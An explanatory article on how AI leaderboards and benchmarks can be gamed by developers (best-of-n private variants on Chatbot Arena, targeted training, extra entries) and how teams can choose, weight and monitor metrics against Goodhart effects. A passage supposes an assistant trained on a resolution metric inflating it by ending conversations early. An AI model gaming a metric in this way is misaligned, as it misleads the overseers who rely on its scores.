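Under mean win rate, finding the smallest set of tasks to train on is harder than sorting a list, because training on a given task may help against one rival but not another. Gordienko and colleagues show that the problem is equivalent to shift bribery, a problem in social choice theory in which someone pays voters to move a candidate up their ballots. Here the tasks are the voters, and training on a task is the bribe. The problem is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

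It is NP-hard to find the smallest set of tasks that would put a model on top, but this offers almost no practical protection. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and standard optimisation software found the exact minimum for all the models on both benchmarks. A known fast algorithm also finds a set that is at most one and a half times the minimum, plus one, so if ten tasks are enough, it finds no more than 16. A developer who doesn't mind some wasted effort can skip the calculation and train on every task.

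### Testing many variants and publishing one

The second tactic needs no test data. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, users enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The organisers use these votes to estimate a score for each model. If one model scores 100 points higher than another, it should win about 64% of the contests between them.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) audited the leaderboard using data on 2 million contests and 243 models. It found that some companies tested several private variants of a model at the same time and could choose which score to make public. It counted 27 private variants that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models, and 10 that Google tested in the same period. It found none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers work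 for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they acknowledge their interest in the outcome.

Testing several variants and reporting the best score helps a developer even if the variants are all equally good. If the noise in the scores follows a bell curve, the highest score among 27 equal variants will on average be 2.0 standard deviations above their true level. This is again best-of-n selection, but here the scores differ only because of noise.

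The number of votes determines how many points a developer can gain by picking the best of several equal variants. When two models are evenly matched, one percentage point of win rate corresponds to about 7 points of score. After 3,000 votes, the win rate has a standard deviation of about 0.9 percentage points, or 6 points of score. The best of 27 equal variants therefore gains about 13 points. After 163 votes, it would gain about 54 points.

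Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, estimated this more carefully by resampling 4,676 real contests, with a median of 163 per model. The best of 27 variants gained 45 points. Messing projects a gain of 10 points with 3,464 votes, the median number a model has when it joins the live leaderboard.

If a language model replaces the human voters, more votes don't solve the problem, because any single judge and prompt will have quirks that affect every contest. With one judge and one prompt, Messing projects a gain of 41 points even at 3,464 votes per model, assuming the developer can exploit the choice of judge and prompt as well as luck in the contests. Averaging over three judges and five prompts cuts the projected gain to 7 points.

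### The dispute over how much it matters

*The Leaderboard Illusion* gives much larger figures. Its summary of findings reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, but its description of the simulation reports about 50 points from testing 20. These figures are hard to reconcile because the first implies that the variants' scores have a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the second implies about 27.

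In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs Chatbot Arena, objects that the researchers chose the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. LMArena estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This is close to Messing's estimate and the rough calculation above, so the lower figure is more believable for equally good variants.

Even a small gain can matter when models have similar scores. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. LMArena correctly replies that the difference is within the expected noise, but the experiment was meant to show that a developer can benefit from noise by entering a model twice and keeping the better score.

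Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of a larger model, both candidates for release. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. If variants differ in quality, most of the gain from testing them may be real. Suppose the standard deviation is 20 points for the variants' true scores and 6 points for the noise. The best of 27 variants will then score about 42 points above the average. About 38 of those points reflect what voters prefer, and 3 or 4 are luck.

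This explains much of the disagreement. LMArena argues that helping developers find their best model is good, and that the part of a score gain due to luck fades as new votes come in after release. Singh and colleagues argue that a company with many entries can outrank one that has better models on average but enters only one. Both arguments can be right, but the gain that lasts reflects only what Arena voters like, and a variant chosen on that basis may be no better at anything else.

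LMArena said that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes. This should help, but how much depends on whether the old votes still count. If a model gained 11 points by luck in its first 3,000 votes, and the leaderboard averages those with 2,000 new ones, more than half of that gain remains.

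LMArena also denies favouring large companies. Its testing policy has been public since March 2024, and it says that any developer can test as many variants as capacity allows. But it promised to state explicitly that every developer may test several variants, which suggests the earlier policy was not entirely clear.

LMArena had first responded that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, pointed out that this doesn't address the selection problem. A company can test dozens of variants and release whichever scores highest.

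### Llama 4 Maverick

The score may also belong to a model that the public can't use. In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Chatbot Arena. According to the news article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, users were confused because Maverick didn't seem better than models ranked below it. The article suggests this may have been because Meta had entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality".

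Maverick illustrates a different problem from the 27 private variants, though people often cite them together. New votes can remove an advantage due to luck, but for Maverick they would only have confirmed that voters liked the conversational version. The remedy is to check that the model on the leaderboard is the one people can use.

### Extra entries and extra data

On a leaderboard based on votes, a company can also benefit from entries that never win, which is the problem of irrelevant alternatives. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) examines the effect of adding ten copies of whichever existing model most helps a chosen model's rank. Most chosen models gained between one and seven places, but one rose from 19th to 4th.

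*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) examines a rule that discourages companies from entering copies of their own models. Each company ranks its models in advance, and no model can receive a higher score than one its company ranked above it. If a company enters two identical models and the lower-ranked one gets a high score by luck, that score is capped at the other model's score. But the rule gives some companies a reason to lie about their rankings. A company with no chance of winning overall might hope to win a separate leaderboard with its second-best model. An unlucky score for its best model would limit the second-best model's score, so the company may prefer to rank the second-best model above the best. The paper therefore considers a version that overrides a company's ranking once there are enough votes to order the models confidently.

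Private variants also let a developer collect more prompts. When Cohere went from one variant to three, the share of prompts it could collect rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on different mixtures of data, keeping the training budget fixed. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but did little for its performance on other tasks.

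LMArena objects that the result doesn't show the model would rise on Chatbot Arena itself, because ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as the judge. Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard and Chatbot Arena have a correlation of 98.6%. A test with human voters could settle the question, but a correlation across existing models can't.

### Does the ranking still follow ability when everyone prepares?

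The task-count measure assumes that only one developer is trying to game the leaderboard. In *Leaderboard Incentives*, Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) model the case where every developer can pay for extra training aimed at the test and earns a reward that depends on its rank. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer could gain by changing only its own.

Suppose Model A would score 60 without extra training and Model B would score 58. Each additional point costs 1 unit of money, and first place is worth 10. If neither developer trains for the test, B's developer can take first place for slightly more than 2 units. A's developer then adds a few points, and the two keep overtaking each other until winning would cost B's developer more than 10 units. B's developer gives up, A's developer stops paying for training it no longer needs, and B's developer can again win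 cheaply. No combination of choices is stable, so either model may be ahead at any time.

Suppose the leaderboard's organisers first fine-tune both models on the same task data. This uses up the easy gains, so each further point takes 6 units. If A is still 2 points ahead, overtaking it would take more than 12 units, and first place is worth only 10. B's developer therefore has no reason to try, and A stays first without extra training.

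Chen and colleagues prove that if a stable outcome exists, it ranks the models by their underlying ability. Current benchmarks generally have no stable outcome. Under some further conditions, enough equal fine-tuning guarantees exactly one, in which no developer trains further for the test. This gives organisers another reason to use equal fine-tuning, which made benchmarks agree more closely in the earlier experiments.

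They also estimated how much fine-tuning this would take, using Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. After each model had been fine-tuned for 3,000 steps, a developer would need at least 384,668 further steps to change the ranking. This figure probably overstates how hard it would be to reorder close competitors, because each model tested has at least twice as many parameters as the next one down, while leading commercial models often score within a few points of each other. The plotted training runs also stop at 3,000 steps, so the estimate presumably relies on extrapolation.

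In this model, a correct ranking means one that is correct for the abilities the benchmark rewards, which may not be the abilities users need. Competition may also make models more alike. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) describes an analysis by Donahue and Raghavan in which ranking by ordinary win rate can encourage developers to build similar models, while some weighted versions encourage them to specialise.

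### Keeping the tasks secret

*Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, models an evaluator who cares about performance on all socially relevant tasks but has tests for only some of them. The developer may know about others. (The manuscript's NeurIPS 2026 footer isn't evidence that the conference accepted the paper, because it was already there in June 2026, before the conference normally announces its decisions.)

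Suppose four skills matter equally, and a model has limited capacity, so the squares of its four skill levels can add up to at most 1. The evaluator can test only two of the skills. If the evaluator publishes the tests, the developer's best choice is a level of 0.71 on each tested skill and zero on the other two, for an average of 0.35 across all four. If the evaluator keeps the tests secret and picks one at random, a developer who thinks any of the four skills might come up will choose 0.5 on each. This raises the average to 0.5, even though the evaluator still cannot test two of the skills.

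Truong and colleagues prove that a fixed, published set of tasks cannot guarantee the best outcome if it leaves out something that matters. With random private tasks, the loss depends on how far the developer's beliefs about the test differ from what is socially important. In the example, secrecy works because the developer overestimates what the evaluator can test. A developer who correctly guessed which two skills the evaluator could test would specialise as before.

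Repeated testing makes it easier to guess. In the model, each round reveals the tasks that the evaluator used. If the developer's initial beliefs match what matters, then after t rounds with k tasks each, the loss is at most

4B × kt / (kt + N),

where N is the number of possible tasks and B is the largest difference between any two models on a single task. With 400 possible tasks and 4 tasks per round, this limit passes B after 34 rounds. Since the loss can never be greater than B anyway, the guarantee is then worthless. Using fewer tasks per round slows the leak but makes scores noisier. Cutting the number from 16 to 4 roughly doubles the standard deviation of the score.

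Tasks can leak even if the evaluator never publishes them. Singh and colleagues point out that a company serving its model to Chatbot Arena through its own interface can collect every prompt the model receives. Other private tests have the same weakness if the evaluator sends questions to the developer's servers. A developer can also adapt to the general style of a test without seeing particular questions. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that some models may have overfitted to the formats and topics popular on Chatbot Arena, even though users keep writing new prompts.

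Truong and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators keep looking for gaps in their tests and adding tasks to fill them. Replacing old questions with new ones of the same kind isn't enough, because the developer can still learn which kinds to expect. They tested this in a simulation based on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The simulation had 400 tasks and eight underlying skills, four of which the evaluator initially missed. Without corrections, the loss kept growing over 200 rounds, and grew faster when each round revealed more tasks. When the evaluator corrected its mix of tasks by 10% or 20% per round, the loss rose at first and then shrank.

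The simulation shows that the strategy can work, but the simulated developer follows the model's assumptions, and real evaluators may not be able to correct their tests as quickly. Truong and colleagues report that HELM added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers elsewhere produced hundreds every year. Outsiders also can't check a private test for wrong answers or unfair questions.

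## How should a team choose, weight and monitor its metrics?

Suppose a company has three versions of an assistant that answers customers' questions. The company wants to release one now and keep training it. Metric 1 is the share of test questions that the assistant resolves without passing them to staff. Metric 2 is the share of its answers that contain no false claims.

| Version | Metric 1: resolved | Metric 2: no false claims |
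|---|---|---|
| X | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Y | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Z | 0.68 | 0.76 |

All three versions are on the Pareto front, so the scores alone don't settle the choice. The company could take six steps:

1. State the decision, and the failure that each metric should detect.
2. Find out why the metrics disagree.
3. Divide the metrics into targets, floors and held-out checks.
4. Set the weights as exchange rates.
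5. Test how far the choice depends on the weights and on noise.
6. Before training any further, fix the conditions for stopping.

The evidence for these steps comes from separate cases and experiments rather than from a test of the whole procedure, and is stronger for some steps than others.

### Which failure does each metric detect?

Kohavi and colleagues (2012) describe an online experiment at Microsoft's search engine Bing in which a bug gave some users very poor results. Bing judged its progress partly by market share and revenue, and both seemed to improve, with distinct queries per user rising by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Both metrics were accurate, but neither showed that the search results were worse. Presumably people searched again when they didn't find what they wanted, and clicked on more adverts because the ordinary results were so bad.

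A team can look for such gaps by describing a bad system for each metric that would score poorly on that metric but well on the others. In the example, an assistant that passes every question to staff scores poorly only on Metric 1, and one that makes things up scores poorly only on Metric 2. An assistant that ends conversations too early could score well on both, because the company may count those questions as resolved. So the company adds a third metric, the share of customers who don't need to ask again within a week.

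*Data-Driven Metric Development for Online Controlled Experiments* (Deng and Shi, 2016) emphasises directionality and sensitivity in a goal metric. A metric has directionality if a rise reliably indicates an improvement, and sensitivity if a real improvement moves it enough for the team to notice. Queries per user is sensitive but lacks directionality, since it can rise because people like the search engine or because they can't find what they want. The company's third metric has a clearer direction but takes a week to measure and may barely move.

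When a team chooses a proxy metric, whether it moves in the same direction as the outcome may matter more than how strongly the two are correlated. *PROXIMA* (2026), which proposes a reliability score for proxies, reports that decisions depended mostly on this agreement in direction. That result comes from two public datasets and 80 simulated experiments, so it may not hold everywhere.

### Is there really a choice to make?

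Before weighing one metric against the other, the company should rule out causes of disagreement unrelated to its priorities, such as sampling noise. If it tested each version on a separate set of 400 questions, the difference between two versions' scores has a standard deviation of about 0.03. The gaps of 0.06 are about two standard deviations, so the order is probably right. With 100 questions per version, the gaps would be about one standard deviation, and the order of a given pair would be wrong about one time in six.

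The company should also run all three versions with the same instructions, tools and settings. If it has fine-tuned only one of them on customer conversations, it should give the others the same training before comparing their potential. In the experiment by Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, equal preparation removed about half of the disagreement between benchmarks.

### Targets, floors and held-out checks

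A floor suits a metric when no gain elsewhere could make up for a bad enough score. Suppose the company would rather keep its human staff than use an assistant that makes false claims in more than 35% of its answers. It sets a floor of 0.65 on Metric 2, which removes X whatever the weights are. The level of the floor needs as much thought as any weight, because a floor of 0.72 would also remove Y and leave only Z.

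Noise also affects whether a system appears to clear a floor. With 400 questions, Y's score of 0.70 has a standard deviation of 0.023, so Y clears the floor by about two standard deviations. With 100 questions, the margin would be only about one standard deviation.

A Bing (2013) blog post describes a plan to let advertisers add extra links to their adverts, provided this raised average revenue per user without degrading key measures of user engagement. The links raised revenue but degraded user metrics, so they failed the test, even though the post puts their value at tens of millions of dollars. A company that would accept some loss of engagement for that much money should write down how much loss it would accept for a given gain in revenue, instead of setting a fixed minimum for engagement.

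The company makes Metric 1 its training target, uses Metric 2 as a floor, and holds out the third metric, repeat contact. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, show why a target can't also serve as a check. They took the systems entered in a 2024 competition for finding documents that help answer questions, and reordered each system's documents using Umbrela, a language-model judge that rates relevance. Human assessors' ratings showed that this improved the results, so the judge was useful for building systems.

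Umbrela was much less useful for evaluating these systems afterwards. It disagreed with the human assessors about which system was better in 18% of pairs, more than twice as often as for the original systems. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with Umbrela but only 0.68 to 0.72 with the human assessors.

Dietz and colleagues suggest reserving one family of language models for evaluation, although overlapping training data may still give it the same biases as other families. They also suggest taking a majority vote of several judges, excluding any related to the system being tested. Human checks should cover individual answers as well as rankings. In earlier work that Dietz and colleagues cite, metrics that ranked systems exactly as people did correlated at only 0.12 to 0.61 with people's individual labels.

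### Weights as exchange rates

A weight of 0.55 on Metric 1 is hard to defend or dispute, because few people have a view about such a number. They may well have a view about how many resolved questions they would give up to avoid a false claim. Let r be the number of points on Metric 1 that are worth one point on Metric 2. The weight on Metric 1 is then

w = 1 / (1 + r),

and Metric 2 gets the rest.

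Moving from X to Y costs 6 points on Metric 1 and gains 10 on Metric 2, which is worthwhile if r is above 0.6. Moving from Y to Z costs 6 and gains 6, which is worthwhile if r is above 1. Without a floor, the weighted sum therefore selects:

| Value of one point on Metric 2, in points on Metric 1 | Weight on Metric 1 | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 | Below 0.5 | Z |
| Between 0.6 and 1 | 0.5 to 0.625 | Y |
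| Less than 0.6 | Above 0.625 | X |

Suppose an unresolved question costs £4 in staff time, and an answer with a false claim costs £3 in complaints and corrections. Then r is 3/4, the weight on Metric 1 is 0.57, and Y is the best option. Y remains best if a false claim costs between £2.40 and £4. Once the floor rules out X, the lower limit no longer matters, so the company only has to ask whether a false claim might cost more than £4.

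An exchange rate like this is reasonable over a limited range. The hundredth false claim of the day may do far more harm than the first, for example if it attracts a journalist, and a constant rate doesn't account for this. Setting a floor is a crude but simple way to handle the worst part of the range.

### How much does the choice depend on the weights?

Suppose the company's managers disagree, and put the weight on Metric 1 anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7. They are also still arguing about the floor, so they keep X in the comparison. For each version, they can calculate how much of the weighted total they would lose by choosing it if a particular weight turned out to be right:

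| Choice | Loss if the weight is 0.4 | Loss if it is 0.55 | Loss if it is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.048 | 0.012 | 0 |
| Y | 0.012 | 0 | 0.012 |
| Z | 0 | 0.006 | 0.036 |

Y is the safest choice because it never loses by more than 0.012, even though it wins for only an eighth of all possible weights. Z wins for half of them and X for three-eighths, so choosing the version that wins for the most weights would favour Z. But that method treats a weight of 0.01 as being as plausible as 0.5, which nobody at the company believes.

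The scores need the same treatment. If Y had resolved eight fewer of its 400 questions, its score on Metric 1 would be 0.72, and no weights would put it ahead of both X and Z. The company can allow for this by resampling its test results many times and repeating the choice on each sample. If Y wins in only half of the samples, the managers should probably collect more data before adjusting the weights further.

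### Deciding in advance when to stop

The company releases Y and trains it further to raise Metric 1. It should set the stopping conditions before this training starts, because people who see Metric 1 rise will be tempted to explain away a fall in other metrics. Metric 1 won't show that fall, just as the weak judge's score showed no sign of a problem in the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues.

A team could check Metric 2 on new questions every 50 training steps and stop training if it falls below the floor. If each check has a 5% chance of failing through bad luck alone, the chance of at least one false alarm over 20 checks is 64%. Stopping only after two failures in a row cuts this to about 4%, but the team would notice a real problem one check later.

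The company shouldn't use repeat contact in this rule, because that metric would then stop being a held-out check.

Some harms take a long time to appear, so the team should also decide when to make its final check. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most didn't think effects commonly change from good to bad over time, but they named content quality as an exception. Facebook, for example, removed several quality signals from the ranking of posts for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. A change that makes an assistant's answers more pleasing but less accurate could likewise increase use at first and reduce it later.

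A team needs to monitor its metrics as well as its systems. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) reports that the best score on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI recommended the benchmark in February 2026 as a replacement for a flawed one, but withdrew the recommendation in July after an audit found that about 30% of the public tasks were broken. A team that gave the benchmark a fixed weight in February would have needed to revise its composite within half a year.

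### Learning weights from past outcomes

The £3 and £4 in the example are guesses. A company with enough history could instead estimate how much each metric has mattered for an outcome it cares about, such as whether customers stay. Online platforms have tried this for years, because they run thousands of A/B tests, which show different versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users. A platform usually judges a test by an overall evaluation criterion, which Sigerson and colleagues define as a single metric for deciding whether a change succeeded. The long-term outcome, often called the north star, tends to be too slow or noisy to judge a test by, so platforms build the criterion from faster metrics.

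Suppose the company has tested many earlier changes to its assistant, and measured how each affected both metrics and the share of customers who stayed for six months. It finds that

change in customers staying ≈ 0.20 × change in Metric 1 + 0.15 × change in Metric 2.

This gives an exchange rate of 0.15/0.20 = 0.75, the same as the cost estimate, and Y wins again.

Two papers use past experiments to set the weights. *Learning Metrics that Maximise Power for Accelerated A/B-Tests* (2024) takes experiments with a known winner and finds the weights that separate winners from losers most clearly relative to the noise. In *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023), Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues choose weights as an investor chooses a portfolio, balancing how well each metric follows the long-term outcome against how noisy it is. The best weights therefore depend on the size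 of the new experiment.

Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, deals with the case where the north star is available at the end of the test but very noisy. The method has four main steps:

1. Estimate how much the measured effects vary by chance within an experiment.
2. Estimate how the true effects on the different metrics vary together across past experiments.
3. Calculate the weights from the formula below, and drop any metric whose weight is negative.
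4. Rescale the remaining weights so that they add up to 1.

For large enough experiments, the best weights are approximately proportional to

(Σ + (1 + z²) × 2Ω/n)⁻¹ Γ.

Here Σ describes how true effects vary and move together across experiments, and Γ is the part of Σ that relates each metric to the north star. Ω describes random variation between users, n is the number of users in each group, and z is the threshold for statistical significance. As n grows, the noise term shrinks towards zero and the north star gets all the weight.

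Chou applied this to 15 tests at Netflix, with clicks as the fast metric and plays as the north star. With fewer than about 2 million users per group, all the weight went to clicks. At the median size of 5 million, clicks got 52% and plays 48%, and at 25 million plays got about 90%. Clicks got more weight in the smaller tests because Netflix could measure them much more precisely, not because it valued them more. Learned weights therefore reflect both how important a metric is and how precisely it can be measured, so they don't show a team's values on their own.

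The blended metric had a higher expected return than clicks or plays alone at every size. But Chou calculated these returns from the same model that chose the weights, so they are weaker evidence for the blend than they appear.

Most teams will have much less evidence than they think. Sigerson and colleagues point out that a team needs at least as many long experiments as metrics in the criterion, and that platforms tend to end experiments early when the results are obviously bad. In *The Noise Is the Signal*, Provenzano (2026) examined 262 experiments at the online retailer Zalando. Only about 10% of the variation in the measured effects on the north star metric reflected real differences between experiments. For a typical candidate metric, a few experiments dominated the results so heavily that the full set provided only about as much information as ten equally informative ones.

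A bias also arises when one group happens to contain keener shoppers, because that group will look better on both the fast metric and the north star even if the change did nothing. The usual advice is to estimate this shared error and subtract it. Provenzano agrees that this gives better estimates of how closely the true effects move together, but shows that it can make it harder to pick the best metric.

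Suppose metric A has a true covariance of 1.0 with the north star and a shared error of 1.0, and metric B has a true covariance of 0.8 and a shared error of 0.4. The measured covariances are then 2.0 and 1.2, a gap of 0.8. Subtracting the shared error leaves 1.0 and 0.8, a gap of 0.2, while the noise from having few experiments stays the same. The company would need 16 times as many experiments to rank A and B as reliably as before.

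In simulations based on the Zalando archive, the uncorrected method ordered 81.7% of pairs of metrics correctly. The method that removed the shared error most aggressively ordered 64.3% correctly, and a mild correction that left the shared error in place ordered 85.4% correctly. These results depend on the better metrics also having more shared error, which was true at Zalando but may not be true elsewhere.

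Given these problems, a simple criterion is often sensible. The experts in the Sigerson study generally found that a short-term version of the north star metric was hard to improve on. They also distrusted complicated indices, partly because nobody could explain to managers why the index had changed.

### Why fitted weights can fail after optimisation

The coefficient of 0.20 on Metric 1 reflects what happened when the company made ordinary improvements, which resolved more questions and kept customers by giving better answers. Training that targets Metric 1 may raise it in another way, such as by ending conversations early. The coefficient would then no longer apply, even though the original calculation was correct.

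In a similar example from one of the experts, a platform finds that engagement after 7 days predicts engagement after 60 days, and then starts sending users a notification every 7 days. The notifications raise 7-day engagement, so it no longer predicts 60-day engagement well. Manheim and Garrabrant call this causal Goodhart.

Suppose a point on Metric 1 is now worth only 0.05 to the company instead of 0.20, while a point on Metric 2 is still worth 0.15. The exchange rate rises from 0.75 to 3, and the weight on Metric 1 should fall from 0.57 to 0.25. With the old weights, training would still favour Metric 1, even though it has lost most of its value.

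To detect the problem, the company has to collect outcomes for systems that it has already optimised. More data of the old kind won't reveal it, because Chou's method, like most others, assumes that new experiments resemble past ones. A few long experiments on optimised systems may be enough. Sigerson and colleagues say that even one such experiment can test an existing criterion, although learning a new criterion takes many more. The company should also use one group of customers to make the decision and another to measure its benefit. When Provenzano used the same customers for both, the apparent benefit of the uncorrected method more than doubled, from 0.249 to 0.562.

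### Correcting a metric after training on it

A team may want to keep using a metric that it has optimised, for instance to compare the new system with older ones. MintAdjust, the correction that Pombal and colleagues propose for translation, estimates what the metric would have shown without the optimisation. They tested it on the Tower entry in WMT's 2024 competition, whose translations COMET had chosen. The procedure was:

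1. Take translations from a system that made no use of COMET. Here this was the same Tower model, writing its most probable translation directly.
2. Score each of them with COMET and with four other metrics: chrF, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX.
3. Train a model to predict the COMET score of a translation from its other four scores. Pombal and colleagues used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many small decision trees.
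4. Score the competing systems' translations, including those that COMET had chosen, with the four other metrics.
5. Use the predicted COMET scores in place of the real ones, and average them for each system.

If COMET has overrated a translation and the other metrics haven't, the predicted score will be lower than the score COMET gave. The method needs human ratings only to test whether it works.

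Pombal and colleagues compared it with AutoRank, the WMT organisers' method of combining metrics, which they rebuilt from the same four metrics. The figures show agreement with human judges (soft pairwise accuracy, where 1 is perfect) on comparisons that involve the Tower entry:

| Method | All competitors | Strongest competitors |
|---|---|---|
| AutoRank | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| COMET, uncorrected | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
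| MintAdjust | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

MintAdjust beats AutoRank, but it hardly improves on the compromised metric it is supposed to correct. About four-fifths of its average lead over AutoRank among the strongest competitors comes from one of the 11 language pairs, Czech to Ukrainian, where MintAdjust scored 0.68, AutoRank 0.34 and uncorrected COMET 0.67.

Other versions did better. Accuracy over all competitors rose to 0.8656 when Pombal and colleagues used only metrics that compare the translation with a reference and trained the predictor on all the other systems. AutoRank reached 0.8340 with the same metrics. The 0.8656 score was the best of 18 combinations, so some of the gain may be luck, but the reference-based metrics gave the best result for every choice of training systems.

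The test covered only one optimised system and one target metric. The other metrics are partly compromised, because choosing translations by COMET also inflates the scores of related metrics. A random forest can't predict a score above the highest in its training data, so it may underrate a system that really has become much better.

In the company's case, the method is probably more useful as a warning than as a correction. Suppose Metric 1 rises to 0.90 after training, but a model fitted to conversations with the original versions predicts only 0.78 from the other metrics. The gap could come from a real improvement that the other metrics miss or from conversations that ended too early. Staff can read the conversations with the largest gaps to find out which.

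### Should anyone publish a single ranking?

Some researchers would not weight the metrics at all. Rodemann and Blocher (2024), in *Partial Rankings of Optimizers*, argue that two systems are incomparable when each is better on a different criterion. They propose a partial order, which ranks one system above another only if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one.

Rodemann and Blocher compared three algorithms for training neural networks on eight test problems, judging each algorithm by how well it did in a fixed time and how quickly it reached a given standard. Each problem produced its own partial order of the algorithms. They measured how typical each order was of the whole set instead of averaging the orders. The least typical came from a model trained on the text of *War and Peace*, where the simplest algorithm beat two enhanced versions of itself. An average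 over the eight problems could easily have hidden this result, which a benchmark designer can use to decide whether that problem belongs in the set.

There is a similar case for publishing profiles, which list a system's scores on every metric. Readers can then apply their own priorities. A hospital and a games company could reasonably choose different versions from the same scores for X, Y and Z.

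But the partial order ranks none of X, Y and Z above another, and the company still has to release something. If a benchmark's publisher refuses to rank the systems, many readers will probably average the columns themselves, which sets the weights without anyone having thought about them. Rodemann and Blocher had a similar problem in ordering their names on their paper. They had contributed equally, so they flipped a coin, according to a footnote.

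A publisher can avoid both extremes by giving the profile together with the exchange rates at which each system wins, as in the company's table. Readers can then see which system wins at their own rate, and how close that rate is to one that would change the answer. This takes three lines for two metrics, but ten metrics involve nine exchange rates, so the publisher would have to offer a calculator or results for a few typical sets of priorities.

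None of this helps if the scores are wrong. Ganhotra argues that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail that reports how people reviewed the tasks, what hidden requirements the tests contain, and what the publisher did to prevent leaks. If part of a benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the publisher should give a second score for that part. The company would then publish Metric 1 twice, once for all 400 questions and once for those where staff had confirmed that the customer's problem was solved.
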